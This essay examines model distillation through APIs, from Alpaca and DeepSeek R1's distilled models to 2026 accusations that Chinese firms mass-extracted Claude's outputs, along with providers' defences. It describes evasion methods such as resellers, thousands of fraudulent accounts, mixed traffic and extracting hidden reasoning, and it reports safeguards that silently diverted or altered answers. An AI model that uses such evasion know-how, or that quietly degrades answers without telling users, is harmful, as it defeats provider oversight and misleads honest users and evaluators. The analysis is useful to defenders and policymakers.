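Stanford researchers showed in March 2023 that distillation could cost less than $600. They spent less than $500 collecting 52,000 instructions and responses from an OpenAI model, and under $100 on computing to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Meta model on them. In the researchers' own small blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times.

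The match was partly superficial. Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's outputs for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitators closed little of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters often missed their factual errors. Using a stronger base model improved the imitators far more than adding training examples.

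DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a much stronger result with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The company used about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning, to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved on the first attempt, as reported in DeepSeek's paper. One row is for a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

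| Model | AIME 2024: competition mathematics | GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench: programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two 32B rows are the best evidence that reasoning can transfer. Both models started from the same base, and the one that learned from R1's written reasoning did better on all three tests. These tests have definite answers, so style can't explain the difference. A developer can filter out the teacher's mistakes most easily in mathematics and code, so the gains may be smaller in other subjects.

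DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could read all of its reasoning, but every student model still performed below R1. Distillation alone mostly spreads existing ability to more developers, and a student needs further training, such as reinforcement learning, to surpass its teacher. However, a developer who holds the student's weights can use it for further AI research without a provider monitoring that use.

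### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but the report describes resellers that spread traffic across large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

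| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censored replies to political questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, account data traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
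| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Account and infrastructure data, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

The volumes are large enough to matter for training. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models. Even if an agent needed 50 exchanges per job, they would cover 260,000 jobs, about two-thirds of the number of agent records used to make a small Qwen model much better at repairing software.

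DeepSeek's smaller total could still have been useful because DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student model improves through its own attempts instead of copying Claude's. One of the main limits on training research skills is the lack of a program that can score them, and Claude's grades can replace such a program to the extent that Claude is a competent judge.

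None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic described its evidence and said that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases, but outsiders couldn't check the accusations because it released totals instead of account records. The totals also don't show how much any model gained. Anthropic has interests at stake, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the companies' rapid progress makes those limits look less effective than they are.

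OpenAI had made a similar accusation 11 days earlier. It wrote to a congressional committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved on from extracting reasoning to more complex methods that combine generated data, extensive cleaning and training on preferences.

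In their September advisory, the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures.

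Government agencies may have evidence that companies lack, so the advisory adds some weight to Anthropic's account. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 until September, months after R1. The advisory may have combined several campaigns. The mistake doesn't show that there was no distillation, but it makes the advisory weak evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

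Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. No API restriction could have kept that model's outputs from Moonshot.

American lawmakers have proposed several responses. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which she thinks would buy time to develop models safely. Another bill, from October, would have the government's standards institute define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). A definition is needed because AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones.

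Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the US had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, its export blacklist, in response to these accusations. A proposed defence bill would stop the Department of Defense from using many Chinese models or anything substantially derived from them. The developers would lose some customers, but the bill would not limit what they can extract.

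### Defences and their costs

The table compares the main ways to limit what outsiders get from an API. The weaknesses and drawbacks are partly inferred from how each defence works.

| Defence | What it takes away | Main weakness | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | The steps between question and answer | Answers and tool commands stay visible | Harder to find out why a model failed |
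| Account checks | Anonymous access in bulk | Resellers and borrowed identities | Delay, loss of privacy, refusal in some countries |
| Usage limits | Large volumes from one account | Many accounts, each below the limit | Interrupted work for heavy users |
| Altered answers | Reliable training examples | Developers can test what they collect | Wrong or weaker answers for anyone misidentified |
| Contract terms | Permission to build a competing model | Hard to detect violations or enforce terms abroad | Uncertainty about what research is allowed |
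| Staged access | The newest model, for a time | Ends at general release | Fewer people can test or use the model |

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on results. Its post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that its new measures reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures protect Claude's reasoning in particular, which Anthropic calls the most valuable kind of data for distillers, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Two classifiers look for attempts to extract this reasoning, and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

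Customers receive Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form and send it back with later messages so the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that makes newer models accept the encrypted reasoning only if the earlier conversation is unchanged, which blocks a known way of extracting the hidden text. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so a distiller can't continue saved conversations after a ban.

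The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in the data a distillation campaign collects is important. If the campaign would have collected eight million reasoning examples, a 90% cut leaves 800,000, as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and a 99% cut leaves 80,000. Even a small remainder can help a good base model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 27% to 50% by fine-tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen problems with reasoning from a Google model. So few examples probably bring out ability the model already has, which makes them less useful to a developer trying to match the frontier.

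The figure also comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own platform, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers learned to look like ordinary customers, the measured volume would fall while they kept collecting data. They could also have moved to another provider. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, a practice that no check on new accounts would catch.

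Earlier defences may have been weak. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent requests that a classifier flagged as distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. The advisory nevertheless alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, Moonshot did it within about three months of the release. Anthropic also said in October that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai had not responded when The Straits Times published *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

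The new measures cause problems for honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes an agent's tools partway through. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If this applies evenly to legitimate requests, an agent that makes 1,000 a day would lose at most about one a day. But mistakes probably cluster among people whose work resembles distillation, such as researchers who study how models reason. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including wrongly blocked ones, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Clubic adds that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and doesn't know how long the defences will work.

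Altered answers create a worse problem for research. The agencies recommend subtly changing responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also suggest sending suspects to weaker models without telling them. An independent evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts can look like a distiller. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, a weaker model solves 40%, and the provider secretly diverts a quarter of the evaluator's requests to the weaker one. The evaluator would publish a score of 55% and could not detect the error.

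The agencies say that distillers use elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a company with a large budget may spot altered answers sooner than a student with a few hundred dollars.

### A limit on AI research itself

Anthropic has also restricted the use of its API for building AI, even when customers were not copying Claude. The system card for Fable 5 mentioned safeguards on requests related to frontier language-model development, which the company added because it was concerned about speeding up AI progress overall. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that the announcement did not mention these safeguards. Anthropic told users when a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to a weaker model, but not when the safeguards on AI development took effect.

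After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made its hidden safeguards visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. Anthropic called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

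That change made the limit fairer, but it also shows that the limit withholds little. Opus 4.8 did the engineering in the NeurIPS and alignment-failure studies. A customer who falls back on it loses some quality and speed but still has an agent that can post-train a model. A stricter limit would have to refuse much of the everyday machine learning work that universities and businesses do, because that work uses the same code.

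### Staged release

A company can also give a new model to a few organisations first. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests, and it uses a programme called Daybreak to extend access with less restrictive safeguards.

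These arrangements can delay distillation because distillers can't collect outputs from a model they can't access. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If distillers start that quickly, withholding a model from the public for three months should delay their work by about three months. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the public got its first model of that class, Fable 5, in June.

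During a staged release, the company's own staff can use the model throughout, so this approach may widen the lead of the best-equipped laboratory. Independent researchers need an invitation to study it. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but it didn't say whether OpenAI would qualify.

Developers have so far used staged release far more to limit cyberattacks than to limit AI research. OpenAI's safeguards on the public GPT-6 Astra covered cyber requests, and two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had rated the model High for self-improvement. Anyone who buys access can use that model's engineering skills, subject to any other limits OpenAI sets.

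### How much time API limits can buy

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long a lead currently lasts. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

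Four months is not the amount of time that API limits buy. Distillers were at work throughout the period, so the figure describes a lead that was already leaking. The benefit of stopping them would be the extra lag on top. It depends on how fast they would progress without a teacher:

lag after T months = L₀ + (1 − s) × T

where L₀ is the lag today and s is their speed without distillation as a share of the frontier's speed. If they could keep up three-quarters of the pace, a lag of four months would grow to seven after a year. At half the pace it would grow to ten, and if distillation made no difference, it would stay at four. Nobody has measured s.

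According to the Institute's estimates, the lag on cyber tasks has shrunk by two or three months since 2025. If distillation caused all of that, stopping it might restore those months. A few extra months would be useful for fixing a dangerous software weakness, but would do much less to stop outsiders from eventually building capable research agents.

The lag alone can't show that open-weight developers catch up through distillation, because they also read published research, employ skilled engineers, buy or rent chips and run their own reinforcement learning. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, since September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1's scores four months later. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. The advisory alleges that distillation contributed to R1,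 but R1-Zero suggests that a good part of the reasoning ability can come from practice on problems with checkable answers.

The lag can also change for reasons unrelated to outsiders' methods. It shrinks if leading companies hold back their best models, or if open-weight developers train for the benchmarks in the index. It grows if the leaders speed up, even when distillation helps others as much as before.

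API limits on a teacher model become much less effective once someone publishes the weights of a model distilled from it. Other developers can then run the published model and collect as many outputs as they like, with the reasoning visible. For example, Tom's Hardware cites a report in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as early training data for its Inkling model. An API defence therefore has to stop every capable distiller that would publish its weights, because other developers need only one such model.

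Anthropic's new defences offer a chance to measure the effect. They came into force between late August and October 2026, so with a lag of about four months, any change should start to appear in open-weight models released in early 2027. The defences hide reasoning but leave an agent's tool commands visible. If open-weight models fall further behind in mathematics and science but keep up in tool use, distilling that reasoning had probably been helping them. If they fall behind equally in all three, the cause will be harder to identify, because a chip shortage or faster progress by frontier models could also explain it.
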